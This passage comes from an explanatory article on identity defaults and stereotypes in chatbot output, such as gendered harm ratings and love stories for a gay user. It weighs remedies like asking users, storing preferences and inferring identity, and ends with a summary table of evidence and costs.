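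Both studies also asked whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average answer, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), was 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man. Five other recent models also rated abusing a man as more acceptable. Fulgu and Capraro attributed the similar gap they found in GPT-4 to tuning, but Bolzoni and Capraro point out that people are also more willing to harm men in such dilemmas, so models may have learned this bias from text.

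A correction that works in only one direction doesn't help a male nurse, just as the persona audit's mostly female chefs didn't help male chefs. Increasing a group's share also doesn't fix how a model describes its members, as the biographies of women showed.

### Ask him, or remember what he said

With all the remedies so far, the chatbot still has to guess what the nurse wants. If he told it that he wanted a love story about two men, it could avoid the default, and if he also said that he didn't want a story about prejudice, it could avoid the stereotype.

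If the first image isn't right, the user can tell the model what to change, which Google describes as the normal way to use Gemini. This works well for someone who notices the problem and knows what he wants. But the extra work always falls on the people the default doesn't fit.

If a chatbot asks a clarifying question, every user has to answer it. In the example where 80% of users belong to the majority, a chatbot that would otherwise always write majority characters would have to ask 100 people to prevent 20 mismatches, and the other 80 answers would change nothing. That is a lot of extra effort for users who want a short story, but not for those who want a wedding speech.

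Evidence is mixed on whether asking users questions improves fit. In the experiment by Bose and colleagues, asking five questions about style often worked worse than asking none and assuming average preferences, so a model has to ask about the right things. There seems to be no comparable test of questions about characters' identities.

A chatbot that stores the answer only has to ask once. Some products already let users store instructions themselves. Google's Gems, for example, are customized versions of Gemini that can save detailed instructions. The nurse could write once that he likes love stories about two men, and every later story could reflect that.

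It matters whether the chatbot stores an instruction or a fact about the user. An instruction such as "Write love stories about two men" should affect only stories. If the record is "The user is gay," the model might bring that into a question about holiday plans, as Gemma 3 did when it played a gay man and wrote about disapproving relatives. A colleague could also see this sensitive information on a shared computer. Either record can go out of date, and a man who has just got divorced may not want to keep reading about happy husbands.

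Inferring identity from old conversations is riskier than asking. When a group is small, even a guess that sounds accurate can create far more mismatches than it prevents. Suppose a chatbot correctly classifies 90% of a group's members and 90% of everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of 1,000 users, the chatbot is wrong about 100 people, compared with 200 if it had assumed that everyone belonged to the majority. If the group makes up only 2%, the chatbot is still wrong about 100 people, compared with 20 if it had assumed the majority. In that case, about 84% of the users the chatbot classified as members would not belong to the group.

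| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to avoid stereotypes | Stereotype | Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, perhaps by chance | Very cheap, but can overshoot |
| Choosing identities outside the model | Default, in sets of characters | Gives the chosen mix by design | Someone must choose the mix; the model may still stereotype |
| Checking finished text | Stereotype | A classifier could identify stereotypes in personas | Misses defaults; still needs human reviewers |
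| Verbalized Sampling | Default, mainly in sets | Text 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse; no data on who appears | More to read; some loss of quality in the basic version |
| Training on data from the target population | Default, and possibly stereotype | Small models came close to people's variety on surveys | Suitable data is scarce |
| Tuning for variety | Default | Gemini showed a range of people, even where history ruled it out | Factual errors; possibly one-way corrections |
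| Rewriting prompts to suit the context | Default | Best results on 60 image prompts | An extra step; relies on another model's assumptions |
| Asking the user | Both | Mixed for style; apparently untested for identity | Effort, including for users who gain nothing |
| Storing preferences | Both, if the user states them | Little direct evidence | Privacy; outdated records; wrong guesses if the model infers them |
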